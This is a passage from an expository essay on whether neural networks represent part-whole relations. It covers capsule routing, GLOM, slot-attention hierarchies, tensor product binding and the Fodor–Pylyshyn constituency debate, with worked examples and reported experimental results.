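5. The update rule raises each score by the agreement between the vote and the result: bᵢⱼ ← bᵢⱼ + pᵢⱼ · vⱼ. The procedure then returns to step 2.

Sabour and colleagues recommend three rounds of routing. According to the survey *Learning with Capsules* (2022), agreement is a dot product, which equals the cosine of the angle between two vectors when both have length 1.

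Suppose a picture contains a wheel and a handle, and the next layer has one capsule for bicycles and one for wheelbarrows. Each vector's direction represents orientation. The wheel's vector is (0.8, 0) and the handle's is (0, 0.8), a quarter turn away. Suppose also that a bicycle's handle is a quarter turn from its wheel, while a wheelbarrow's handle points the same way as its wheel. The matrix from handle to bicycle therefore undoes a quarter turn, and the other three matrices don't rotate anything. If all four matrices also multiply lengths by 2.5, both parts vote (2, 0) for the bicycle, so they agree. For the wheelbarrow, the wheel votes (2, 0) and the handle votes (0, 2), so they disagree.

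In the first round, every coupling is 0.5. The bicycle's weighted votes add up to (2, 0), which squashing reduces to (0.8, 0), and the agreement with each vote is 1.6. The wheelbarrow's weighted votes add up to (1, 1), which squashing reduces to about (0.47, 0.47), and the agreement with each vote is 0.94. Both parts' couplings therefore shift towards the bicycle.

| Round | Coupling to bicycle | Coupling to wheelbarrow | Length of bicycle vector | Length of wheelbarrow vector |
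|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.92 | 0.16 |

If the handle turned to point the same way as the wheel, the results for the bicycle and the wheelbarrow would swap. The same two parts can therefore make different wholes, which fusion in classical mereology doesn't allow. Capsules can also represent repeated parts, such as a bicycle's two wheels, because CapsNet has separate low-level capsules for different locations. But it assumes that each location contains at most one thing of each type.

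A part's couplings to the wholes in the next layer add up to 1, so the part can't belong fully to two of them. This suits a nose, which belongs to one face, but a wall shared by two houses would have to divide its coupling between them.

### Looking for the tree

Sabour and colleagues intended the strong couplings to form a parse tree, a branching diagram in which each part has one parent. Their evidence came mostly from how well their network, CapsNet, recognised digits. It misclassified 0.25 per cent of handwritten digits, compared with 0.39 per cent for a conventional network. When pairs of digits overlapped heavily, its error rate was 5.2 per cent, compared with 8.1 per cent for a conventional network. CapsNet also classified 79 per cent of distorted digits correctly, compared with 66 per cent for a conventional network, although neither had trained on such distortions. These are good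 results for a design based on pose, but they couldn't show whether the capsules stood for parts, because the digits had no labelled parts.

Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, tested whether the couplings in CapsNets form a parse tree. They trained 121 CapsNet architectures on handwritten digits and small photographs. They reasoned that a parse tree should differ between pictures, so a capsule should send its output to different wholes on different images.

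To measure this, they took the standard deviation, across images, of a capsule's coupling to each of its n possible targets. They divided each standard deviation by √((1/n)(1 − 1/n)), the value for a capsule that always chooses exactly one target and chooses each equally often. The capsule's routing rate is the average of these ratios over all targets. They call the rate times n the expected number of targets.

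Their main example had four layers of 16 capsules, followed by ten output capsules, one per digit. It reached 99.2 per cent accuracy on ordinary digits. These are the averages over ten trained copies:

| Layer | Live capsules | Routing rate | Expected number of targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 | 0.30 | 4.50 |
| 2 | 14.9 | 0.25 | 1.72 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 0.30 | 1.79 |
| 4 | 5.9 | 0.38 | 3.78 |

Mitterreiter and colleagues conclude that routes in the middle layers are almost fixed. A capsule that always chose the same target would have an expected number of 0 rather than 1, so the number isn't a literal count. A capsule that switched evenly between two of seven targets would score about 2.9, which means 1.72 indicates very little switching.

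The low scores also reflect dead capsules, which stay almost inactive on every image. On average, nine of the 16 capsules in the third layer and ten in the fourth were dead. The expected numbers in the table are close to the routing rate multiplied by the number of live capsules in the next layer. For the second layer, this gives 0.25 × 7.0 = 1.75, compared with 1.72 in the table. The routing rate is only slightly lower in the second layer than in the first, so the fall from 4.50 to 1.72 is mostly due to having fewer live capsules to route to.

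Capsules become permanently inactive because of how training adjusts their matrices. The adjustment to a capsule's matrix is proportional to the capsule's activity, and the training signal that reaches the capsule is proportional to the size of its matrix. Once the activity and the matrix are both close to zero, neither can grow again. The output capsules stay active because the digit labels act on them directly.

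Mitterreiter and colleagues conclude that no parse tree emerges in CapsNet. All the capsules in the first layer were active on every image, so none of them could mark a part that only some images contained. The lengths of capsule vectors also changed when a digit was shifted or distorted, although a change of viewpoint shouldn't affect whether a part is present. Networks with every coupling fixed at the same value classified images better than networks with routing.

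The results are strong evidence against the tree that Sabour and colleagues described, but fixed routes are not always a sign of failure. A nostril always belongs to a nose, so a nostril capsule should always route to the same target. Strokes in handwritten digits recur across several digits, so a good tree for digits should vary somewhat, but without labelled parts nobody can say by how much. The test also covers only the couplings, so it would miss a part relation stored elsewhere in the network. Mitterreiter and colleagues tested only the original routing procedure. They expect similar problems in designs that compute couplings in the same way, but not all capsule networks do.

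Renzulli, Tartaglione and Grangetto (2022), in *REM*, report that couplings vary too much, apparently the opposite problem. They rounded the couplings in a trained CapsNet to a few levels and found 8,147 different patterns across 10,000 images of digits. But the network's first capsule layer had over a thousand capsules, and a small change in any of them creates a new pattern, so there can be thousands of patterns even if no capsule clearly switches from one whole to another. Renzulli and colleagues note that the couplings typically have similar values, so neither study found the clear choices that a tree requires.

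Removing some of the network's weights made the patterns more stable without reducing accuracy. But stability alone doesn't show that the couplings describe parts. The patterns were also much more uniform after one pass through the training data, when almost every coupling still had its starting value of one tenth.

### A test with known parts

*SynDaCaTE* (Levi and van der Wilk, 2025) makes up for the lack of labels by generating images in which lines form characters and characters form words. The program that draws each image records the type and pose of every part. The paper divides the problem into finding the parts in an image and working out the wholes from those parts.

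With small training sets, CapsNet classified the images less accurately than a conventional convolutional network. The researchers then gave both networks the internal activations of another network, which they had trained to find the lines. With these inputs, both learned from far fewer examples and reached about the same accuracy. CapsNet's main weakness was therefore in finding the parts, which its routing procedure doesn't address. It was no better than the conventional network at working out wholes from parts, the task it was designed for.

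The best model for that task was a set transformer, which takes an unordered list of parts and has layers that process each part using information from the others. With at least two of these layers, its error was less than a tenth of the error of the other models tested. Because it has no capsules or routing, this result is good evidence that a network can learn to infer wholes from parts without a built-in tree, at least for simple drawings when the network is given the exact parts.

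### Columns and islands

GLOM, Hinton's hypothetical vision system, does away with routing and with capsules for fixed types. Hinton objects that such capsules require a decision about which parts are of the same type. If one capsule represents both eyes and car headlights, its activity doesn't reveal whether the whole is a face or a car. If eyes and headlights have separate capsules, the network can't use the similarity in how they are arranged.

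In GLOM, every location in the image has a column with about five levels, and each level holds a vector. The column over a nostril might represent the nostril, the nose, the face and the person at successive levels. The column over a lip would represent the lip and the mouth at the lower levels, but would have the same face and person vectors above them. Neighbouring locations with nearly identical vectors at one level form an "island", which marks a single object or part. The nose is part of the face if the nose's island lies within the face's island.

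All columns start with different guesses and settle over a number of steps. At each step, the new vector at a given level is a weighted average of four things:

- a prediction from the level below, so that a nose vector suggests a face;
- a prediction from the level above, so that a face vector suggests a nose;
- the vector's own previous value;
- an average of the vectors at the same level in nearby columns, with similar vectors counting more.

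In that last average, the weight that location x gives to location y is exp(βLₓ · Lᵧ), divided by the sum of the same term over all the locations that x attends to. Lₓ and Lᵧ are the vectors at x and y, and β controls how strongly the average favours similar vectors. Suppose β is 5, the vector at x is (1, 0), and its two neighbours have the vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). If x attends to itself and both neighbours, the weights are 0.73 for x, 0.27 for the similar neighbour and 0.005 for the other, and the average is about (0.94, 0.17). The vector at x moves towards its similar neighbour, and the other neighbour barely affects it. Repeating this makes similar neighbours more alike and leaves a sharp boundary where the vectors differ.

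The prediction from above also depends on the location, so the same face vector can predict a nose at one location and a mouth at another. At the face level, the vector has to describe the whole face at every location. In Hinton's example, an object has some pale green parts and some mauve ones. At the level of the whole object, every location has the same compound colour, "pale-green-or-mauve".

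If every part's island lies entirely within one object's island, parthood in GLOM is transitive. Weak supplementation holds too, because when a nose fills only some of a face's locations, the other locations also have part-level vectors, so at least one other part covers them.

The design encourages this nesting but does not guarantee it. In the simplest version of GLOM, locations with the same part vector make the same prediction about the whole, which helps keep a part from being split between two objects.

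GLOM also implies an answer to van Inwagen's special composition question, but only for what the network treats as a unit. Locations make up a whole when their vectors agree at some level, so a nose and a distant tree don't form a whole unless the network gives them the same vector. Agreement comes in degrees, so a researcher listing the wholes has to choose how similar the vectors must be.

### What Agglomerator achieved

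*Interpretable part-whole hierarchies and conceptual-semantic relationships in neural networks* (Garau, Bisagno and colleagues, 2022) presents Agglomerator, a working version of GLOM. Agglomerator divides an image into small patches, gives each patch a column and updates the columns with the four contributions that Hinton described. Garau and colleagues first trained it to give similar outputs for images of the same class, then to name the class.

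Agglomerator's error rate was 0.30 per cent on handwritten digits and 11.15 per cent on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, its error rate was 40.97 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for CapsNet and 27.76 per cent for a conventional network first trained on a larger collection of images. *FedPartWhole* (2024) cites later work showing that Agglomerator fails on more complex natural images, such as those in the ImageNet collection.

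The evidence for parts is weaker than the evidence for classification. Garau and colleagues show a few images in which the islands get larger from the lower levels to the top, where one island covers the object and another covers the background. They didn't compare the islands with labelled parts, so an island could be a patch of similar texture rather than an ear or a wheel.

The islands also seem to contribute little to recognition, so a network can evidently name the object in a picture without grouping its parts. Garau and colleagues consider averaging between neighbouring columns essential for islands. Removing it barely changed the error rate on CIFAR-10, which was 12.7 per cent without averaging and 12.8 per cent with it after the same amount of training.

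Agglomerator also combines two hierarchies. It forms islands, and Garau and colleagues report that its outputs group images by kind, with animals separate from vehicles and deer close to horses. This grouping relates classes of images, so it isn't evidence that the network represents a deer's legs as parts of the deer.

In *Modern GLOM*, Modi and Rawat (2026) describe an implementation of Hinton's proposal as still elusive. They propose using a fixed angle between two vectors to record that one thing is part of another. They show a five-level grouping of a face, but leave quantitative results to a later paper. In their small demonstrations, part vectors settle at right angles to the vector for the whole, but they acknowledge that random vectors with many dimensions are nearly at right angles anyway. The angle from lip to face is also the same as the angle from face to lip, so something else,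 such as the order of the levels, has to determine which one is the part.

### Regions inside regions

A more recent design starts from Slot Attention, a method that divides an image among a fixed number of vectors called slots. The slots compete for patches of the image, and each slot comes to represent the patches assigned to it. These patches form the slot's mask. Ordinary Slot Attention produces roughly one slot per object or region, but doesn't record which regions are parts of others.

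*Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies* (Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues, 2026) adds a second level in two ways. The top-down model divides the image among seven object slots, then divides each object's region among four part slots. A part's parent is the object whose region it came from. The bottom-up model finds 32 part slots and groups them into seven object slots, and a part's parent is the object slot it is most strongly assigned to. Both models learn by reconstructing the output of an existing image network at each level, without labels for objects or parts.

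Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues tested the models on 2,183 images from PACO, a collection of photographs in which people have outlined objects and their parts. They matched each model's masks to the outlines and counted a part as located if its mask and outline overlapped enough, measured as the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. When the part's predicted parent also matched an outlined object, they checked whether that object was the one the part belongs to.

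| Model | Overlap required | Parts located | Parts located and parent matched to an object | Correct parent among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-down | 0.5 | 2.2% | 0.7% | 96% |
| Bottom-up | 0.5 | 1.7% | 0.6% | 98% |
| Top-down | 0.25 | 10.4% | 5.6% | 92% |
| Bottom-up | 0.25 | 10.3% | 5.7% | 92% |

The high accuracy in the last column is based on very few parts. Out of 1,000 outlined parts, the top-down model located about 22 at the stricter threshold, and the test of parents included only seven of these. They are probably easier than average, since a large part of a large object is easier to locate and its parent is harder to mistake.

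The models also work with a coarse grid of 16 by 16 patches, so no mask can closely match the outline of a small door handle. The low coverage therefore understates what the slots contain, but most of the parts people outlined still have no matching slot. The hierarchy didn't help the models find objects either. On PACO, both models' object masks matched the outlines slightly worse than those of an ordinary model with seven slots, and much worse than those of one with 35.

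The researchers also gave the slots to a language model and trained it to caption images and answer questions about them.

| What the language model received | Captioning score | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| All patches, without slots | 104.06 | 49.28% |
| 7 ordinary slots | 99.34 | 47.45% |
| 35 ordinary slots | 99.21 | 48.09% |
| Top-down, 28 part slots | 100.16 | 48.63% |
| Top-down, all 35 slots | 99.85 | 48.41% |
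| Bottom-up, all 39 slots | 97.19 | 47.46% |

The hierarchy helped most in the top-down model and on question answering. When built on two other image networks, the top-down model answered 2.3 and 3.0 percentage points more questions correctly than a model with seven ordinary slots. Much of this gain came from having more slots. In a single-run comparison with those two networks, a model with 35 ordinary slots came within about 0.7 points of the top-down model. Ungrouped patches worked better than any set of slots, but they also gave the language model more information.

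In the main comparison, the part slots alone did slightly better than the part and object slots together. Part slots can therefore help even when the language model doesn't receive the objects they belong to, perhaps only because they describe the image in more detail. These results are evidence that small regions are useful, but not that the model uses a part–whole relation.

Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues suggest that reconstruction is too weak a goal for learning parts. A model can represent a chair as one object, as a back, a seat and four legs, or as many small surfaces, and may reconstruct it well in each case. They propose adding language, video or interaction with objects, because moving together or having a common use is better evidence that things belong together.

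### Pose, location and region

These designs correspond to different ordinary senses of "part". Winston and colleagues characterised a component, such as a cup's handle, partly by its function determining where it sits in the whole. A capsule's transformation matrix records something close to this, because it specifies how the part must sit relative to the whole. The top-down slot model requires only that one region come from within another, so half a car door or a shadow on the bonnet would count as a part, just as any portion of a thing does in classical mereology. GLOM lies between the two. Shared location determines which part belongs to which whole, while the networks linking the levels must learn how the parts are arranged.

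The designs also differ in how far a part of a part counts as a part of the whole. In GLOM it does whenever the islands are nested. Mitterreiter and colleagues read the couplings between capsules as probabilities, and on that reading the link weakens with each step. If a pupil belongs to an eye with probability 0.7, and that eye belongs to a face with probability 0.7, the probability that both hold is only 0.49.

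An engine is part of a car, but no region of a photograph of the car's exterior shows it. To represent the engine, a network needs general knowledge that cars have engines. A capsule network would most naturally store this knowledge in its transformation matrices, and GLOM in the networks that predict one level from another. The slot models have no separate record for each pair of part and whole, because they use the same second-level module to divide every object.

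The general claim that the concept "nose" is part of the concept "face" is therefore mainly about a network's weights. The couplings, islands and masks record only that a particular nose belongs to a particular face. A researcher could find that record in a network's activity without learning how the network represents the general fact. They could also find the general knowledge in the weights of a network that fails to match the noses in a crowded photograph to the right faces.

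## Parts as constituents that fill roles

"Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words but describe different events. Research on compositionality, which studies how the meaning of a whole depends on its parts and their arrangement, explains the difference by roles. In the first sentence, "dog" fills the role of agent (the one that acts) and "man" fills the role of patient (the one acted on). In the second, they swap roles. On this view, "dog" is a part and the thought is the whole. Neither has to occupy a region of space, so the view applies to sentences as well as pictures.

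If the only parts are the concepts of dog, man and biting, the thoughts "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same parts, and extensionality fails. Counting "dog as agent" as a part gives the thoughts different proper parts, but they still conflict with classical mereology if "dog as agent" consists of dog and the agent role. Both thoughts then consist of the same atoms, the three concepts and their roles, and classical mereology allows only one thing made of those atoms. The view therefore needs a kind of composition in which arrangement matters, as it does for strings of letters in Fine's theory.

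### The binding problem

Binding means recording which feature belongs to which object. A network can activate all the right features without doing this, and so fail to record who bit whom. Suppose an image network has separate features for red, green, apple and pear. A red apple beside a green pear activates all four, but so does a green apple beside a red pear. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* uses this example to illustrate the "superposition catastrophe", in which a network combines the features of several objects and no longer represents which feature belongs to which object.

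The right bindings change with every input, but the network's weights stay fixed. Capsules and GLOM were meant to solve this problem, which a fixed hierarchy of feature detectors doesn't solve.

One could instead build the roles into the features, so that "John loves Mary" becomes the set {John-subject, loves, Mary-object}. Fodor and Pylyshyn raised two objections to this in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). One is that a subset need not be a constituent, since {John-subject, Mary-object} is a subset but doesn't correspond to any constituent of the sentence. Constituency thus restricts fusion, because grammar determines which combinations form a unit.

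The other objection is that features for agents and patients can't distinguish some joined thoughts. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" activates exactly the same features as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". A more specific feature, such as "agent of a loving of Mary", would distinguish them, but a network that relied on such features would need about as many of them as a language has sentences.

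### Symbols that contain symbols

Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two machines that infer A from "A and B". The first writes "A" whenever the expression "A&B" appears on its tape. The second is a network in which activity in a node labelled "A&B" causes activity in a node labelled "A". The expression "A&B" contains "A" as a proper part, but the node labelled "A&B" does not contain the node labelled "A". Only its label contains the letter, and changing the labels would not change what the network does.

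They call a system classical if its complex representations have constituents that themselves represent something, and its operations respond to that structure. A representation spread over many neurons doesn't necessarily have such constituents, because the individual neurons need not represent anything.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument also bears on the two kinds of parthood that interpretability researchers use most, inclusion of cases and vector components. Everything that is a cup may have a handle, and "has a handle" may be on the list of features that defines "cup". Fodor and Pylyshyn deny that this makes "has a handle" a constituent of "cup" in the way that "Mary" is a constituent of "John loves Mary". Inclusion of cases is a relation between the things that two concepts apply to, and it can hold even if the symbols for those concepts have no parts. The objection has less force against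 vector components, since the fact that a network adds one vector to another is at least a fact about the representation itself, but a plain sum doesn't record what role each term plays.

### Binding by multiplication

Smolensky's reply uses only vectors. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) gives each role its own vector and multiplies that vector by the vector of the item that fills the role, called the filler. The product, known as an outer product or tensor product, is a grid that contains each entry of the filler vector multiplied by each entry of the role vector.

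Let dog be (1, 2) and man be (4, 1). Let the agent role be (1, 1) and the patient role be (1, −1), which are perpendicular. Both sentences have the same verb, so we can leave it out.

1. Bind each filler to its role. For "dog bites man", dog as agent has the rows (1, 1) and (2, 2), and man as patient has the rows (4, −4) and (1, −1).
2. Add the two grids. "Dog bites man" has the rows (5, −3) and (3, 1).
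3. Do the same for "man bites dog". Man as agent has the rows (4, 4) and (1, 1), and dog as patient has the rows (1, −1) and (2, −2), so the sum has the rows (5, 3) and (3, −1).
4. To find the agent, take the dot product of each row with the agent role and divide by 2, the role's squared length. "Dog bites man" gives (2, 4)/2 = (1, 2), which is dog. "Man bites dog" gives (8, 2)/2 = (4, 1), which is man.
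5. Using the patient role in the same way returns man from the first grid and dog from the second.

The two sentences therefore have different representations, whereas adding dog and man without roles gives (5, 3) for both. Weak supplementation holds for the bound items, since subtracting dog-as-agent from the first grid leaves exactly man-as-patient. The method also handles repeated parts. "Dog bites dog" gives the rows (2, 0) and (4, 0), and dog can be recovered from them using either role.

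The roles don't have to be perpendicular. If agent were (1, 0) and patient were (0.6, 0.8), reading with the agent vector would return dog plus 0.6 times man. The probe (1, −0.75) removes the error because it is perpendicular to the patient role. Adding a third role in the same two dimensions would make exact reading impossible in general, because no probe could be perpendicular to both of the other roles. Smolensky states the general result that a network can extract the constituents without error as long as the structure stays within its capacity, and that accuracy declines gradually beyond that.

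A complete grid can also fill a role in a larger structure. Binding one clause to a "first clause" role and another to a "second clause" role keeps John's love for Mary separate from Bill's hatred of Sally. But each level of nesting multiplies the size of the representation. Binding a filler with 100 entries to a role with 10 gives 1,000 numbers, and binding the result to another role with 10 entries gives 10,000.

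### Containing a part and allowing its recovery

One can calculate the dog vector (1, 2) from the grid for "dog bites man", but it is not a row or column of the grid, and it isn't present in the way that "A" is in "A&B". The dispute over whether it is still a constituent began soon after Fodor and Pylyshyn published their paper.

*Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* (van Gelder, 1989) distinguishes two ways of composing representations. A concatenative method keeps each constituent intact inside the whole. A functional method requires only general, reliable procedures for building the whole from its constituents and for getting them back. The paper's example is a code that assigns a number to every formula in logic. If "not" has the number 3 and "P" has the number 5, then "not P" has the number 2³ × 3⁵ = 1944. Factoring 1944 recovers the 3 and the 5 as exponents,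 but neither appears in the written numeral.

A network can learn such a code. Aydede, in *Language of Thought*, describes a network designed by Jordan Pollack that takes three vectors, such as those for "A", "and" and "B", and compresses them into a hidden layer a third the size of the input. It learns to reconstruct the original three vectors from this layer. The compressed pattern can itself be an input, so the network can represent conjunctions inside conjunctions. According to van Gelder, careful analysis of these patterns found nothing that could count as an instance of the original items.

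Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin rejected the functional standard in 1990. They stipulated that one expression is a classical constituent of another only if, as Aydede quotes them, "the first is tokened whenever the second is tokened". To token an expression is to produce an actual instance of it. They argued that a tensor product can represent a structure without having one, which is again the distinction between vehicle and content. They also argued that constituents that aren't tokened can't cause anything, so no process could respond to them.

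The argument about causes is weak against tensor products because a later neuron whose weights match the agent role responds to whatever fills that role, regardless of the patient. Replacing dog with cat as the agent changes the neuron's input in the same way whether the sentence is about biting a man or a postman. Aydede adds that Fodor and McLaughlin offered little argument for their claim that only intact constituents can guide processing, and that whether the claim is true is an empirical question. He notes that David Chalmers claimed to have built a network that processes structure without intact constituents. Guarini's *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture* also defends tensor products against the charge that they must either implement a classical system or fail to explain how people can recombine concepts.

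Aydede goes further and argues that the classical theory never needed intact constituents. Logicians define a formal language by operations, such as the one that forms a conjunction from two sentences, and any notation works if distinct sentences get distinct expressions and each operation can be undone. Writing symbols side by side is one such notation. If he is right, a successful tensor product network would be a new kind of classical system rather than a rival to one.

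Recoverability alone is too weak a test of parthood. Suppose a library numbers every sentence ever printed, and "dog bites man" is number 57. Anyone with the catalogue can recover "dog" from 57, but only because the catalogue contains the word; the number doesn't. Van Gelder excludes such codes by requiring a general procedure for recovering constituents. For neural networks, we should also ask whether the network or a researcher carries out the procedure, because a researcher's decoder, like the catalogue, may supply structure that the network doesn't use.

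The grid's constituents depend on which role vectors the rest of the network uses to write and read it. Dog and man are the constituents of "dog bites man" only because the network uses the agent and patient vectors. If we read the same grid with the roles (1, 0) and (0, 1), we get (5, 3) and (−3, 1) instead, and those two vectors also rebuild the grid perfectly.

A constituent that only the researcher recovers is therefore just information about a part. A recoverable constituent has a good claim to be a part in the functional sense if the network binds every filler to a role in the same way, and if later layers can read one filler, or respond to its replacement, without disturbing the others. It still isn't a part in Fodor and Pylyshyn's literal sense. But that sense depends on how a system stores its symbols, and they wanted to explain how a system uses them.

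### How a transformer might bind

A transformer keeps a separate activation vector for each token in a text. The sequence of vectors for "dog bites man" contains one for "dog" and one for "man", which comes close to satisfying the literal demand, at least in the early layers. The sequence must also record who bites whom, and this information could be in one token's vector or in the relation between several tokens' vectors.

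*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) surveys the possible mechanisms. The simplest one that uses a single vector is additive matrix binding, which represents the ordered pair (x, y) as Ax + By, where A and B are fixed matrices. Each matrix works like a labelled slot. Applying the two matrices repeatedly can represent a tree, because going left then right generally gives a different vector from going right then left.

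This is closely related to the tensor product. If we write the grid in the example as a list of four numbers, the agent role turns any filler (a, b) into (a, a, b, b), and the patient role turns it into (a, −a, b, −b). Each role is a matrix that acts on the filler. The same holds if the network compresses the grid by any linear map, the usual way to keep tensor products to a manageable size.

Additive binding also resembles attention in a transformer. Attention layers copy information from one token's vector to another's, passing it through a matrix on the way. Wattenberg and Viégas warn that the match is inexact, partly because these matrices preserve only some of the information and may not separate the slots well.

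The other mechanisms work across tokens. A pointer stores the position of another token instead of its content, so the vector for "bites" might record that its agent is the first word. Wattenberg and Viégas report that Prakash and colleagues found attention heads (components of an attention layer) that seem to use positions this way to link an entity to information about its state.

Alternatively, two tokens can carry matching labels. Feng and Steinhardt found evidence of a matrix A_id in language models that maps a token's vector to its label. Two tokens with vectors t₁ and t₂ belong together if A_id t₁ ≈ A_id t₂. In "a red apple and a green pear", the label for "red" might be (0.9, 0.1) and the label for "apple" (1, 0), while "green" and "pear" have labels near (0, 1). The numbers have no meaning by themselves, and the model may use them for something else in the next sentence.

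Matching labels can't make one concept part of another, because matching is symmetric and parthood is not. If the label of "red" matches that of "apple", the label of "apple" also matches that of "red". At most, both belong to a third thing, the red apple, for which the network may have no separate vector. A pointer is asymmetric, but it isn't parthood either, because it only refers to its target and doesn't contain it.

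### Echoes and dark matter

Binding makes a sparse autoencoder's features harder to interpret. In the worked example, dog as agent is (1, 1, 2, 2) and dog as patient is (1, −1, 2, −2). Their dot product is 1 − 1 + 4 − 4 = 0, so a dictionary would have two perpendicular directions for one concept, and the angle between them would not show that both are about dogs.

Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features. With 10,000 concepts and three roles, a dictionary could need 30,000 directions. If the network uses outer products to bind concepts to one another instead of to a few fixed roles, there are 100 million possible pairs (10,000 × 10,000). They cite Bricken and colleagues, who found one feature for prepositions in scientific contexts and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry. We would expect this pattern from binding, but ordinary feature splitting could also produce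 it.

The echoes also reverse the direction of parthood. "Dog as agent" is part of "dog" by inclusion of cases, because it activates on fewer inputs, but "dog" is part of "dog as agent" by composition. A researcher who sees only the list may conclude that the broad concept has split, when the network has put the same concept in two roles.

This has a practical consequence for steering a model. If each token's vector also contains a transformed copy of the previous token's vector, a probe trained on the last token of a prompt might detect toxic text through the copy, Av, where v is the ordinary direction for toxicity. Subtracting Av would then leave v in place, and v may have more influence on the next word. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest, in an argument they describe as speculative, that this could be why the best vector for predicting a behaviour is often not the best one for changing it.

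Dictionaries can also miss constituents, a problem that Wattenberg and Viégas call dark matter. A pair such as "inspiring architecture" may occur too rarely for training to give it a direction, even if each half is common. Matching labels are even harder to detect because a sparse autoencoder finds directions that recur across many inputs, and a label that means "first object" in one text and "second object" in another may not recur in any useful way.

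Echoes would at least be easy to confirm, because if a network binds by matrices, one linear map should turn every agent feature into its patient counterpart. In the example, the map flips the sign of the second and fourth numbers for both man and dog. Wattenberg and Viégas propose looking for such maps among the redundant features in real dictionaries. Finding one would support composition much better than naming the features could, because we wouldn't expect unrelated features to pair up this way.

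### Adding up an image

The evidence that trained networks use tensor products is mixed. Wattenberg and Viégas cite largely negative results by Martha Lewis and colleagues for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They also cite some positive signs in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. Two works from 2025 look for composition in transformers.

In *Exploring Compositionality in Vision Transformers using Wavelet Representations*, Purushottamdas, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested whether a vision transformer represents an image as a sum of its components. The discrete wavelet transform splits an image into a blurred copy and three images of its horizontal, vertical and diagonal fine detail. Adding these four images restores the original exactly. They passed each of the four through the vision transformer separately and combined the resulting vectors from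 the final layer.

The experiment used 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, 60 per cent of them for training. Training left the transformer's own weights fixed and adjusted only each component's weight in the sum, so that the transformer's classifier would give the same answer for the sum as for the original image. A second level of the transform splits the blurred copy again, which gives seven components.

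| Transformer | Components | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy with a plain sum | Accuracy with learned weights | Same answer as for the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base size | 4 | 79.2% | 13% | 77.5% | 87% |
| Large size | 4 | 80.9% | 18% | 79.7% | 92% |
| Base size | 7 | 83% | 0.5% | 51% | 53% |
| Large size | 7 | 82% | 0.3% | 63% | 65% |

Purushottamdas and colleagues conclude that the four components approximately compose in the final layer, but the blurred copy may be enough to recognise the object by itself. In the base-size model, the learned weights were 2.02 for the blurred copy and −0.18, 0.43 and 0.18 for the three kinds of detail, so the sum consists mostly of the blurred copy. The results don't include the accuracy of the blurred copy alone, which would be the natural baseline. Requiring the weights to be non-negative changed −0.18 to 0.34 but left the accuracy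 at 77.5 per cent, so the details seem to matter little.

In this experiment, the part is a band of detail and the whole is the representation of the photograph. The experiment also doesn't test binding, because the four components can't exchange roles. An image of horizontal edges, for example, can't serve as the blurred copy. A test of roles would need pairs of images with the same contents in different arrangements, such as a dog chasing a man and a man chasing a dog.

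### Numbers in order

*Bridging the Divide Between Linguistics and NLP* (McCoy, 2025) describes an experiment that involves roles. The networks, which included transformers, turned a sequence such as 3, 6, 7 into the words "three six seven", or into the same words in reverse. Each network had an encoder, which compressed the sequence into a single vector, and a decoder, which produced the words from that vector. The vector had to record which numbers occurred and where. Here, each number is a part and the sequence is the whole.

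McCoy's method fits a tensor product to these vectors after the network has finished training:

1. Give each number a filler vector and each position a role vector, both adjustable.
2. Bind each number to its position, add the results and apply a linear map, so that the total has the same size as the encoder's vector.
3. Adjust everything until the total is as close as possible to the encoder's vector.
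4. Pass the approximation to the original decoder and check whether it still produces the right words.

The positions could be counted from the left (first, second, third), from the right (last, second to last) or from both ends. McCoy reports a very close approximation and concludes that the networks have implicit symbolic structure, although nobody designed them to have it. McCoy also mentions promising results for networks trained on natural language.

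The fourth step makes this better evidence than a probe. The network's own decoder works with the substitute, so the fitted structure captures what the decoder uses. However, the task requires the network to record order and pack everything into one vector. A language model can leave each word in its own position, so it may not need such a code.

The linear map also makes the result harder to interpret. If the filler vectors have as many dimensions as there are numbers, and the role vectors as many as there are positions, the map can assign an unrelated vector to every pairing of number and position. A good fit would then show that the encoding is a sum with one term per position, but not that "6 in second place" and "6 in third place" have anything in common. Fodor and Pylyshyn made the same complaint about "John-subject" and "John-object", which share nothing but their spelling. To rule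 this out, one could use filler vectors with fewer dimensions, leave some pairings out of the fitting and check whether the tensor product predicts them. If it predicted "6 in third place" from 6 in other places and other numbers in third place, there would be good reason to call 6 a part of the sequence.

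## Parthood as shared neurons and causal effects

A network implements each concept with some machinery, such as a group of neurons and the weights that connect them. One concept may be part of another in the sense that its machinery is part of the other's. This could mean that the neurons for the first concept are among the neurons for the second, or that the network detects the first as a step in recognising the second.

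### Wheels at the bottom, windows at the top

The best-known example of one detector feeding another comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which traced the connections between neurons in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. The paper used "circuit" to mean a set of features and the weights between them. Today's definition is broader, and according to Barez and colleagues, a circuit can also include whole components of a network, such as an attention layer.

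One neuron in a middle-to-late layer of InceptionV1 detects cars. Its weights depend on position, so it responds to windows at the top of the region it covers and wheels at the bottom. A summary of *Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits* also lists the car's body among the inputs. Here, as in ordinary speech, the wheel is part of the car.

But InceptionV1 uses the same sort of connection for other relations. It has separate detectors for dog heads facing left and right, and both excite a later neuron that responds to heads facing either way. A left-facing dog head is a kind of dog head, not a part of one. Curve detectors also receive negative weights from detectors for curves in the opposite orientation. Those detectors are part of the circuit, but the opposite curves aren't part of the curve being detected.

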